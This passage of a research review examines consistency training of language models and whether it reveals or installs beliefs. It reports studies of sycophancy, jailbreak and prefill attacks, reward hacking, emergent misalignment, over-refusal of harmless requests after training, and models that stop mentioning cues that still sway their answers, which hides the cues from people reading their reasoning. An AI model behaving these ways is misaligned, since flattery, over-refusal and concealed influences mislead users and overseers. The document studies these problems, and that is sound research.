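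On an uncertain question, the belief to be revealed is a degree of confidence. In the decision problems, the best models' answers to a single request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of their other answers. A developer could therefore ask a capable model for the probability that MSG is safe before training it to give a particular answer. If it says about 60% in all ten wordings, and takes or refuses bets accordingly, it already has a coherent opinion, and training it to answer a flat yes would overwrite that opinion. If the stated probability swings from 20% to 90% with the wording, or with the reasoning the model produces first, there may be no single probability to recover, and training would have to settle on one, as the settling account describes.

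The clearest case in which training would have to supply an answer is a choice the model has never made. This also happens outside games. When people ask a model for its favourite novel, or for the name of a character it has only just started to invent, it may have no answer until it replies. Training could give it a stable answer, but the number game suggests checking what else that answer affects. A model with a favourite novel should name it when asked and also recommend it to a reader who would like that sort of book.

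## Experiments that train models to ignore biasing prompts

Most experiments on consistency training use biasing prompts, because researchers can attach a cue to almost any question and count how often the answer follows it. Later work builds on a 2024 experiment by Chua and colleagues on GPT-3.5.

### Training on one cue and testing on nine

Chua and colleagues trained the model to disregard only one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and the researchers varied its place in the prompt, so the model could not succeed by ignoring one fixed sentence. They mixed 10,000 BCT examples with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would keep following instructions. They then tested it on nine kinds of cue, with questions from datasets not used in training. One new cue was a black square beside the correct option in every worked example and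 beside a wrong option in the question the model had to answer.

Their measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR). They pick a wrong option for each question and compare how often the model chooses it with and without a cue in its favour:

$$\text{BRR} = \Pr(\text{wrong option} \mid \text{biasing prompt}) - \Pr(\text{same option} \mid \text{clean prompt})$$

If a model chooses a certain wrong option 10% of the time on clean prompts and 33% of the time when a user suggests it, the BRR is 23 percentage points. Subtracting the clean rate matters because a model that often gets a question wrong will sometimes choose the suggested option by chance. The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, so 1 means no change and 0 means the cue no longer has any effect. For two of the cues, the question "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the researchers instead counted how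 often the model changed its answer.

They also fine-tuned a control model on clean prompts paired with its own answers. This training data doesn't link cued prompts to clean ones, so any change in the control comes from the extra fine-tuning on the model's own text.

| Cue | Before | Control | BCT | BCT ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
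| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Black square beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Worked examples that reward judging bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
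| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The most informative success is with the black squares, where the rate fell from 52% to 21% even though the training data contained no squares and a pattern across worked examples is quite unlike a user's opinion. If the model had only learned to skip sentences such as "I think the answer is B", the squares would have kept their effect. This is evidence against a narrow version of the imitating hypothesis, in which the model memorises what trained prompts look like. Training on paraphrases of the suggestion helped considerably, with an average ratio for untrained cues of 0.63, compared with 0.80 when Chua and colleagues used a single wording.

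Two other explanations still fit the successes. The model may already have had an opinion about each question, which biasing cues overrode before training, as the revealing hypothesis says. Or it may have learned to ignore whatever surrounds a question in general, which doesn't require an opinion about the answer. A person can learn to ignore a friend's guesses in a quiz without learning any more of the answers.

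The failures fit the second explanation better. The researchers asked the model which of two texts was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The model changed its answer about half the time when they swapped their order, and BCT made almost no difference. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no cue to ignore. But if training had brought out a settled view about which text was better, the order should have mattered less.

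The inserted arguments are harder to interpret than the other cues. The researchers suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas the other cues draw it towards a particular answer. An argument is also offered as evidence, so someone who holds a belief might reasonably be swayed by one, though not by bad arguments as often as this model was.

Chua and colleagues also had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT, and the control also averaged 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so improvement was possible. A model with a settled answer to each question should give that answer in any wording, so BCT seems to have made GPT-3.5 less susceptible to biasing prompts without making its opinions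 any firmer.

Other results support the same conclusion. On clean prompts, accuracy was 62.9% before training, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% in the control, so the model had not learned better answers. On adversarial tasks in which the model has to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. A habit of ignoring users' mistakes would cause this drop.

The revealing hypothesis could still be true for particular questions. The test sets ranged from common misconceptions to difficult exam questions, and GPT-3.5 probably had a stable answer to some and was guessing at others. If it had a stable answer, resistance to a cue could mean that a belief now governs the answer, but if it was guessing, resistance would mean only that it sticks to its own guess. The averages combine the two cases. Neither gives much support to the installing hypothesis, since a new belief about the question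 should have made the answers to paraphrases agree more.

### Matching answers and matching activations

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with ACT, which matches activations instead of text, on Google models from the small Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They also tested jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing scenario, to get a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

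| Model | Avoided wrong answer: before | BCT | ACT | Jailbreaks succeeded: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

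The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but neither removed it. Accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions changed by less than three points. Copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B had raised its rate of avoiding the wrong answer to 86%, but ACT reached only 64%. The comparison is not exact, because the copying covered every position in the prompt, while ACT covered only the text that the two prompts share at the end.

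BCT and ACT scored similarly but changed the model's activations differently. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the activations on clean and cued prompts, and ACT barely lowered the loss that BCT minimises. A model can therefore learn to answer alike on both prompts while its overall activations become less alike. Because the distance covers everything the activations encode, it does not show that the BCT model represented the answer differently on the two prompts.

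The researchers also trained the same models on answers written by GPT-3.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions then fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, although the training questions came from other datasets. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own answers. Fine-tuning on this scale can therefore change a model's answers far outside the training set, and BCT mostly avoids this because the targets come from the model itself. This favours the view that BCT reveals a model's beliefs rather than creating them. The effect varied between models, however, and Gemma 2 27B lost no accuracy when trained on GPT-3.5's answers.

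The jailbreak results show how a model can become more consistent without becoming more discerning, though refusing a request is not a belief. BCT cut the success of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.9%. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, it also cut the share the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1%. With ACT the share was 95.2%. For BCT, the researchers had kept only the examples in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. Every target answer was therefore a refusal, and refusing more often lowered the loss whatever the reason for refusing. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem. If we explained the trained model's refusals by a belief that the requests are dangerous, we would have to say it believes the same about many safe requests.

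### Other kinds of pressure

The results for BCT look worse in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which compares four methods on five open models. The average BRR ratio on held-out sycophancy questions was 0.78 for BCT, 0.04 for ACT, 0.19 for MLPCT, which matches MLP activations, and 0.019 for AttCT, which matches attention weights. BCT also barely changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. On Gemma 3 27B, their success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%, although Irpan and colleagues had reported a large drop for the same model. The two studies built their training data differently, which may explain some of the difference.

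ACT and AttCT almost eliminated the influence of a suggested option in multiple-choice questions, but the models still mostly agreed with users' opinions. On a set of test questions from Anthropic, which cover subjects such as politics and philosophy, models agreed with the user's view about 90% of the time before training and between 78% and 84% afterwards, depending on the method. A model with no sycophancy would score 50%. The remaining sycophancy fits the masking hypothesis, which predicts that the old tendency survives outside the trained conditions. The models may also have had no opinions on these questions firm enough to keep them from agreeing with the user.

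The researchers then studied four other situations in which context changes a model's behaviour. In one, they placed up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person before a question, which can lead a model to answer as that person. With 32 facts, the untrained model spoke as the harmful figures, who included dictators and fictional villains, 93% of the time. BCT with facts about Hitler reduced this to 0% for all 44 figures they tested, including the 43 left out of training. BCT with facts about Gandhi gave the same result. The training had evidently taught the model not to take on an identity from a list of facts, rather than anything about either man.

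MLPCT also stopped the model from taking on identities, but it made the model's answers less well-behaved when the facts described a benign person, such as Marie Curie. The score for good behavior on these prompts fell from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it from 90 to 100.

ACT, which matches activations, failed on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. On both models tested, BCT eliminated the extra compliance that these attacks caused. On Gemma 3 27B, the extra compliance was 36% before training and 80% after ACT. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations over the prompt are the same whether or not an attacker has written the start of the answer. A loss that compares only those activations is therefore already zero and cannot train the model.

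In a third situation, users rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns with neutral remarks such as "I don't think that's right, try again", and the model's replies began to resemble emotional distress. On everyday requests, 62% of replies at the last turn showed high distress. BCT reduced this to 0%, while the three methods that match activity inside the network raised it to between 85% and 90%. The researchers attribute the increase to the training pairs, because the clean prompt contains only the original question and so gives most of the long conversation nothing to match. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also raised the figure, to 78%, so the matching may be responsible for only part of the increase. The scores measure only the tone of the replies, so BCT may have made them calmer without making the model more likely to keep to a correct answer.

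### What carries over from one pressure to another

The same researchers trained Gemma 3 27B against one kind of pressure at a time and tested it against the others. BCT on jailbreaks lowered the BRR ratio for sycophancy to 0.42 without any sycophancy examples, even though it had not reduced jailbreaks. MLPCT on sycophancy raised the average distress in the model's replies to repeated rejection from 4.50 to 5.91 on a scale of 0 to 10. They argue that training against one pressure also helps with another when both require the same correction, and backfires when they require opposite corrections.

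Their main example of backfiring is uncertain. They say BCT against distress raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, because the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would mean the training helped.

The biographical facts provide a clearer example. After BCT against distress, the model's score improved from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin had also found that resistance to a cue usually weakened when the cue moved. If the model's answers had depended on a belief about who it was, the position of the facts should have mattered much less.

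The behaviors that transfer in these experiments are ways of handling a conversation, such as refusing or staying calm. They can spread widely without the model forming an opinion about a particular question. They also make it hard to test whether training only masked an old habit, since a cue may work again after training simply because the new habit doesn't cover it.

The fourth situation involves models that misbehave when the system prompt from their harmful training returns. With that prompt, between 29% and 40% of their answers on one dataset were misaligned. BCT brought this close to zero, and on that dataset no paraphrase or indirect version of the prompt produced more than 3%. The worst remaining case was a system prompt that told the models to be malicious and evil, for which Gautam and Shah's *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* reports a rate of roughly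 11% to 17%. The original models, which had never had the harmful training, gave misaligned answers to that prompt 60% of the time on average, so the remaining misalignment may be ordinary obedience to the prompt rather than a masked habit.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Training can also leave a cue's influence in place while removing the signs of it. Developers often read a model's step-by-step reasoning to find out what affected its answer, and they can spot the problem from a line such as "the user prefers B, so I will choose B". In BCT, the target answers come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one. Training a model to reproduce them makes it less likely to mention cues, including those that still affect its answer.

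GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned the cues it followed even before training, so BCT could not make it much less open about them. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue, from the original model, the control and the BCT model, and for most kinds of cue none of the responses mentioned it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this loss of openness in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B. It proposes an alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which trains the model to choose the cued answer no more often than it would without the cue, and places no requirement on the rest of the response.

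They sample many responses to a prompt and give each a value $T$, which is 1 if it picks the cued option and 0 if it does not. The average of these values is the rate $p$ for that prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate on the clean prompt. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

Suppose the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A response that picks the cued option gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response gets $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = +0.14$. When the two rates match, every reward is zero. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says, so the model can mention the user's preference without penalty as long as it doesn't pick the cued option more often than it would without the cue.

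Imran and colleagues trained both models to resist misleading arguments, then tested them on six kinds of cue with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. For the questions where adding the cue switched the answer to the cued option, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often, and mentioned the other cues much less on average. After RMCT, neither model mentioned any untrained cue significantly less often, and GPT OSS 20B mentioned the untrained cues more often than before. But GPT OSS 20B mentioned the trained cue less often, so RMCT reduces the loss of cue mentions without removing it.

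Models trained with RMCT also resisted untrained cues at least as well as those trained with BCT. Llama 3.1 8B improved equally under both methods. On GPT OSS 20B, BCT did not reduce the average effect of untrained cues, largely because the model became more likely to defend a wrong answer that had been inserted as if it were the model's own.

One weakness of the measure is that a cue may work on different questions after training than before, and these could be questions on which the model rarely mentioned cues anyway. This is less of a concern for GPT OSS 20B, because cues left out of training switched its answers about as often after BCT as before.

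This is a variant of masking in which the old tendency remains but becomes harder to see. It also weakens a source of evidence about belief. A model's stated reasons help to show what its answer is based on, and BCT can change those reasons while the answer still depends on the cue. The test questions limit what even RMCT could reveal, because they are so hard that models of this size are probably guessing much of the time. When a model is guessing, matching the clean rate makes its guess resistant to suggestion.

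### Training a model that already behaves badly

All the methods that use a clean prompt assume that the model behaves well on it. Irpan and colleagues warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani tested what happens when this assumption fails. They fine-tuned open models to have bad habits and then applied seven consistency methods, in 602 training runs. One habit was reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Another was sycophancy, which the models learned from examples in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The test was whether they would also confirm a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the right answer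 is 6).

Because the size of the effects varied so much, Africa and Mani mainly report how often training reduced the habit.

| Habit | Runs in which the habit weakened, all methods | Average change after BCT | Average change after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

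A fourth habit, relying on accidental patterns in the data, increased in half the runs and decreased in the other half. The increase in sycophancy after BCT was not statistically reliable by itself, but the pattern across all methods was.

The sycophancy result seems to contradict that of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models, since the earlier study began with ordinary models whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, while their own models were already so sycophantic that their clean answers often were too. Their example of a clean prompt doesn't fit this explanation well, because it only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no answer to agree with.

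The experiments also suggest that training suppresses habits that vary and strengthens habits that are stable. The sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking outputs varied widely. When a small and a large model produced training answers for the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison measures stability only indirectly, since two models can differ from each other while each is stable.

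Some of the improvement did not depend on consistency. Africa and Mani also trained models on their own single most likely answer to each prompt, without comparing it with other answers. Reward hacking still fell by 7 points on average, and sycophancy hardly changed. Two of the methods that choose or revise answers raised sycophancy by 4 and 8 points on the same measure. The GPT-3.5 control also became somewhat less biased just from training on its own text. A study that credits consistency training with bringing out a model's real opinion needs a control of this kind.

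These experiments complicate the choice between revealing and installing beliefs. A model that confirms 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 may well be able to work out that it is 6. If consistency training reliably brought out what a model knew, it should have made the correct answer more common. It made wrong confirmations more common instead, so an answer that is widespread after training is not necessarily the one the model had represented as true. Stable answers before consistency training don't show this either, because Africa and Mani had just fine-tuned the model to be sycophantic. Consistency training strengthened a tendency the fine-tuned model already had, but the two steps together installed a new one in the original model.

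The effect of consistency training also depends on the model's earlier training. It raised sycophancy by almost 20 points on average in Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the sycophantic habit. In the versions that Meta had already fine-tuned as assistants, the average change was close to zero. Hofweber and colleagues had argued that fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth the standard for a model's states, but that training for agreement cannot. The difference between the versions fits that view, though it could also arise because the assistants had learned to contradict users politely.

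## Experiments on paraphrase, negation, inference and self-description

Training against biasing prompts teaches a model to give the same answer to a question with or without the bias. Beliefs also constrain each other, so someone who thinks Berlin is north of Paris should deny that Paris is north of Berlin. Experiments that train relations between the answers to different questions can therefore test whether a model trained to give one answer also gives the answers that follow from it.

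### Coherent authors and an incoherent model

A model can learn to contradict itself from text even if no individual writer contradicts themselves. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, begin with an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suggest that such cycles come from combining many people's judgments one sentence at a time.

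Suppose three people rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them Ana, Bea, Cleo; the second Bea, Cleo, Ana; and the third Cleo, Ana, Bea. Each ranking is coherent, but two of the three people think Ana is taller than Bea, two think Bea is taller than Cleo, and two think Cleo is taller than Ana. A model that gave each comparison a probability equal to the share of people who agree with it would assign about 0.67 to all three, although they can't all be true. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

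To test the explanation, Betz and Richardson trained 120 T5 language models from scratch on texts in an artificial language, so the researchers knew every opinion in the training data. The language has names for 200 items and two relations, which can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors wrote the texts. Each author held a coherent ranking of some of the items, stated comparisons from it, and drew conclusions from them. For example, an author might write that player 2 is taller than player 1 and player 9 is shorter than player 1, so player 2 is taller than player 9. In half of the groups, authors could compare only items fewer than 50 places apart. Each model learned from 100,000 texts by one group.

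To find out what a model believed, Betz and Richardson hid the relation in a sentence and read off the probability the model gave to "taller than". They then checked sets of three comparisons that cannot all be true. If the model's degrees of belief in them are $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$, coherence requires

$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 \le 0$$

Degrees of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 pass. Degrees of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail by 0.2, and the three tennis comparisons fail by about 0.33.

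The models roughly followed the vote. When more than two thirds of the authors could state a view on a comparison, the mean squared gap between the model's degree of belief and the authors' vote share was at most 0.024. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints, and models tended to violate more constraints when their authors' combined votes also violated more. The correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained, but it supports the idea that voting is one source of the contradictions.

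### Training a model on its own inferences

Betz and Richardson then trained the models on text the models had generated. The procedure imitates reflective equilibrium, a method described by the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls in which someone works through a few of their beliefs at a time and revises those that don't fit. At each of 600 steps, the researchers took 200 comparisons that the model tended to believe and had it continue each one five times. They kept well-formed sentences from the texts that the model scored as most probable, hid the relations, and trained the model to fill them in. They didn't label comparisons as true or false, and the training objective had no term for consistency.

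Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Ana is taller than Bea" and 0.8 to "Bea is taller than Cleo", but only 0.3 to "Ana is taller than Cleo". "Cleo is taller than Ana" then has a probability of 0.7, and the violation among the three incompatible comparisons is 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. Because the model has learned to write arguments, it may state the first two comparisons and conclude that Ana is taller than Cleo. Training on this sentence raises its probability. If it reaches 0.8, the probability of the opposite falls to 0.2 and the violation disappears. Betz and Richardson found that the models sometimes wrote sentences to which they gave a low probability, and that far more of the sentences followed from earlier ones in the same text than contradicted them.

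Among models trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely and could state only nearby comparisons, further training on the models' own texts reduced violations from roughly 15% to under 4%, and the average violation also shrank. As a control, the same models were instead trained further on the authors' texts. This produced no comparable improvement, so the gain came from the models' own texts and not from extra training.

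Betz and Richardson also measured how far the models' degrees of belief were from 0.5, to check that they were not just moving to 0.5 on every comparison. In models that began overconfident, this distance dropped sharply and then rose again, in some cases above that of the authors' vote shares. So the models had not become coherent by moving all their degrees of belief to 0.5. The degrees of belief also changed less and less during training.

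Betz and Richardson describe the result as a new belief state, which is most naturally read as saying that the training installed beliefs. In the tennis example, the three degrees of belief are equal, so they don't determine which comparison the model should give up. Whichever it gives up, it ends with a ranking that the original model did not hold. The authors' texts as a whole did not support that ranking either, since their combined votes went in a circle.

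But the training started from comparisons the model already believed strongly and used a pattern of inference it had already learned. Models that began more coherent also moved less from their starting beliefs, as one would expect if training keeps existing beliefs where they fit together and builds new ones where they don't. A sharper test would compare separate runs from one starting model. If the runs all ended with the same ranking, the starting weights must have favoured it, whereas different rankings would mean that the result depended on the samples the model happened to write. Betz and Richardson ran the procedure four times from each model, but they plot their results as averages over models.

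Their results also leave open whether the new beliefs were more accurate, because there was no true ranking of the items. To test untrained consequences, the researchers used random comparisons from the whole language, which has only 79,600 sentences that compare two different items. A run generated up to 600,000 texts before filtering, so it may have trained the model directly on many of the tested sentences.

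In follow-up experiments reported in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson gave self-trained models a new piece of evidence, such as one new comparison, and let self-training continue. The models adjusted their other degrees of belief in rough agreement with Bayesian conditionalisation, the rule that someone who learns $E$ should then believe $H$ as strongly as they previously believed it on the supposition that $E$. With self-training switched off, the models were much worse at keeping their beliefs coherent as they learned. This fits the idea that evidence becomes a belief partly by changing other beliefs.

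These experiments used a language that has no "and", "if" or "some", and models small enough to train by the dozen. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it is an open question whether contradictions in models trained on ordinary text come from voting, and whether such models could repair themselves in the same way. Ordinary text also includes fiction, jokes, lies and authors who contradict themselves.

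### Choosing the statements that fit together

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied a related idea to ordinary language in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method can start with statements from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that the starting ones imply or contradict, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then looks for the most probable way to mark all the statements true or false without contradiction, and fine-tunes the model on those marked true.

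This method can correct an error without anyone supplying the right answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "MSG is poisonous in small amounts". The model treats this claim as implying that ripe tomatoes and Parmesan, which contain a lot of natural glutamate, are poisonous, but it gives those claims probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.3. If all three claims are true, their combined score is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If all three are false, it is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the claim about MSG, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

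Akyürek and colleagues reported that accuracy at fact-checking and text generation rose by 3% to 26% across three datasets when the starting statements came from a trusted source. When the model wrote the starting statements itself, fact-checking accuracy rose by 12% on one dataset of commonsense claims. This second result favours the view that consistency training reveals beliefs, since the better answers could only have come from information the model already had. It is weaker evidence that a model accepts a statement's consequences without being trained on them, because the method writes out those consequences and trains on them.

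Studies in 2026 have extended this work by applying the consistency requirement to a model's probabilities, testing newly learned facts under pressure, or training a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour.

### Answers that drift when the model repeats itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation, so that each answer follows the previous ones. Let $\theta_n$ be the model's probabilities for its next answer after it has given $n$ answers, $A_1$ to $A_n$. They test whether

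$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The equation allows the probabilities to change, but not in a predictable direction. Suppose a person gives option A a 50% chance and knows that she will give it 70% after hearing herself answer five times. She has no good reason to wait for those answers, because they are not evidence about the question.

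Llama 3.1 8B failed this test on commonsense questions. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the shift by putting a few seed answers into the prompt, which the model had given when asked the question in the ordinary way. They then trained it into the weights with a self-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1 < k_2}\left[ H\left( \text{sg}(\hat{p}^{(k_2)}), \hat{p}^{(k_1)} \right) \right]$$

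Here $\hat{p}^{(k)}$ estimates the model's probabilities for the $k$-th answer from now, averaged over possible answers in between. As in ACT, sg holds these later probabilities fixed, and the cross-entropy $H$ is lowest when the earlier probabilities match them. Training therefore moves the model's early answers towards its later ones, up to six answers ahead.

The training greatly reduced drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. It used only questions from CommonsenseQA (CSQA), but drift also fell on science questions from ARC and on TinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, then its calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident it was and how often it was right.

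| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 61.2 / 0.246 | 80.5 / 0.125 | 78.0 / 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 / 0.176 | 62.6 / 0.162 | 50.0 / 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 / 0.128 | 80.7 / 0.126 | 78.0 / 0.197 |
| After training, five seeds | 62.2 / 0.157 | 80.5 / 0.085 | 77.0 / 0.067 |

The training made the model more consistent, but its accuracy hardly differed from that of ordinary answers. With five seeds, the trained model was better calibrated than ordinary answers on all three tests, but with one seed its calibration was worse on ARC and slightly worse on CSQA.

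Kim and colleagues interpret the settling as a sign that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it does not reach immediately. This is the revealing hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with their own results. If the model reached its true beliefs by repeating itself, we would expect the resulting answers to be at least as accurate as ordinary ones. Without seeds, the model was right on 50% of the CSQA questions, compared with 78% when it answered normally. Some of the gap may arise because the 50% estimate includes early, unsettled answers, or because the instruction to keep answering is unusual. Still, seeding the model with its ordinary answers brought accuracy back to the ordinary level, so its first reply to a plain question seems a better guide to what it knows.

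Another, simpler explanation of the settling, suggested by Kim and colleagues, is that a model given its own previous answers can detect how varied they are and continue in the same way. Someone who has written "C, C, A, C" may carry on mostly with C because of the pattern and not because of any view about the question. In the guessing game, by contrast, the model's choice was not written anywhere, and its reported choice kept changing. The self-consistency loss teaches a model to predict where its repetitions will lead. This may improve its stated confidence, but the experiment did not test whether its answers to related questions also changed.

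### New facts and their neighbours

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how firmly a model believes a fact, centered on its answers to related questions. They first collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that six other AI agents had given that name.

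Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), therefore also counts the model's answers to an average of about eight neighbouring questions, which concern things one would expect someone to know if they knew the fact:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}(\text{target}) \times \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(\text{neighbour } i) \right)^{1/m}$$

Each $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts in which the model gave the correct answer. A model that always gets the target and two of its four neighbours right, and gets the other two right half the time, scores $1 \times 0.25^{1/4}$, or about 0.71. Despite its name, the measure rewards correct answers, not agreement between them, so a model with a perfectly coherent set of false beliefs would score zero.

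Among facts that a model initially always got right, misleading context reduced accuracy less for those with higher NCB scores. When Xu and colleagues exposed Qwen3-30B to a single misleading peer, its accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed similar gaps. This does not establish that knowing the neighbours of a fact makes a model harder to mislead about it, because training on a lot of text about a subject would probably cause both.

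Xu and colleagues then tried to give a model robust new beliefs. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and first taught it the correct answers in many paraphrases. In structure-aware training (SAT), a frozen copy of this model was the teacher. The student had to match the teacher's probabilities for the answer while reading either related information or irrelevant background text. This is close to bias-augmented consistency training, except that the researchers had just taught the model the answer it had to keep.

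| Test | Before training | Paraphrases only | Questions built from supporting evidence | Paraphrases, then SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no misleading context | 4.8% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy under peer pressure | 8.2% | 20.1% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy under misleading sources | 4.6% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 63.0% |

The paraphrases installed the new answers. The consistency step made those answers much harder to change but did not raise accuracy on the plain question. Neither step alone would have produced an answer that was both stable and correct. Consistency training can therefore help install a belief even if it adds no content.

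The experiment does not test whether the new facts became beliefs by the researchers' own standard. The comparison of training methods reports accuracy on the 100 facts and on general tests, but not the NCB score after training. SAT puts neighbouring information into the prompt but always trains the model to give the same answer, and does not train it on neighbouring questions. A trained model might keep answering that Marcelo Viana was vice-president without answering other questions about him any better than before.

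Resistance to misleading contexts is also ambiguous evidence of belief, because some of the contexts attributed a false claim to an academic paper or a well-known news outlet, which might reasonably sway someone who believed the truth. Xu and colleagues warn that the same method could make false information resistant to correction.

### Which side gives way

When a model gives conflicting answers to paraphrases or neighbouring questions, the conflict doesn't determine which answer training should preserve. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tests both choices, using the self-descriptive objective (here called explanation training), the self-alignment objective (behaviour training) and a mixture of the two. Its experiments include a task with a correct answer and one without.

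The task with a correct answer used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to write out realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the bias of only 50. For 40 of the others, they then asked the model to state the bias and rewarded it according to how well the stated bias $p$ predicted flips that the model itself had written:

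$$\phi = \frac{1}{h+t}\left[ h \log p + t \log(1-p) \right]$$

where $h$ and $t$ are the numbers of heads and tails. For a sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.61 and a stated bias of 0.5 scores −0.69. An extra penalty kept the flips from changing, so only the statements could move.

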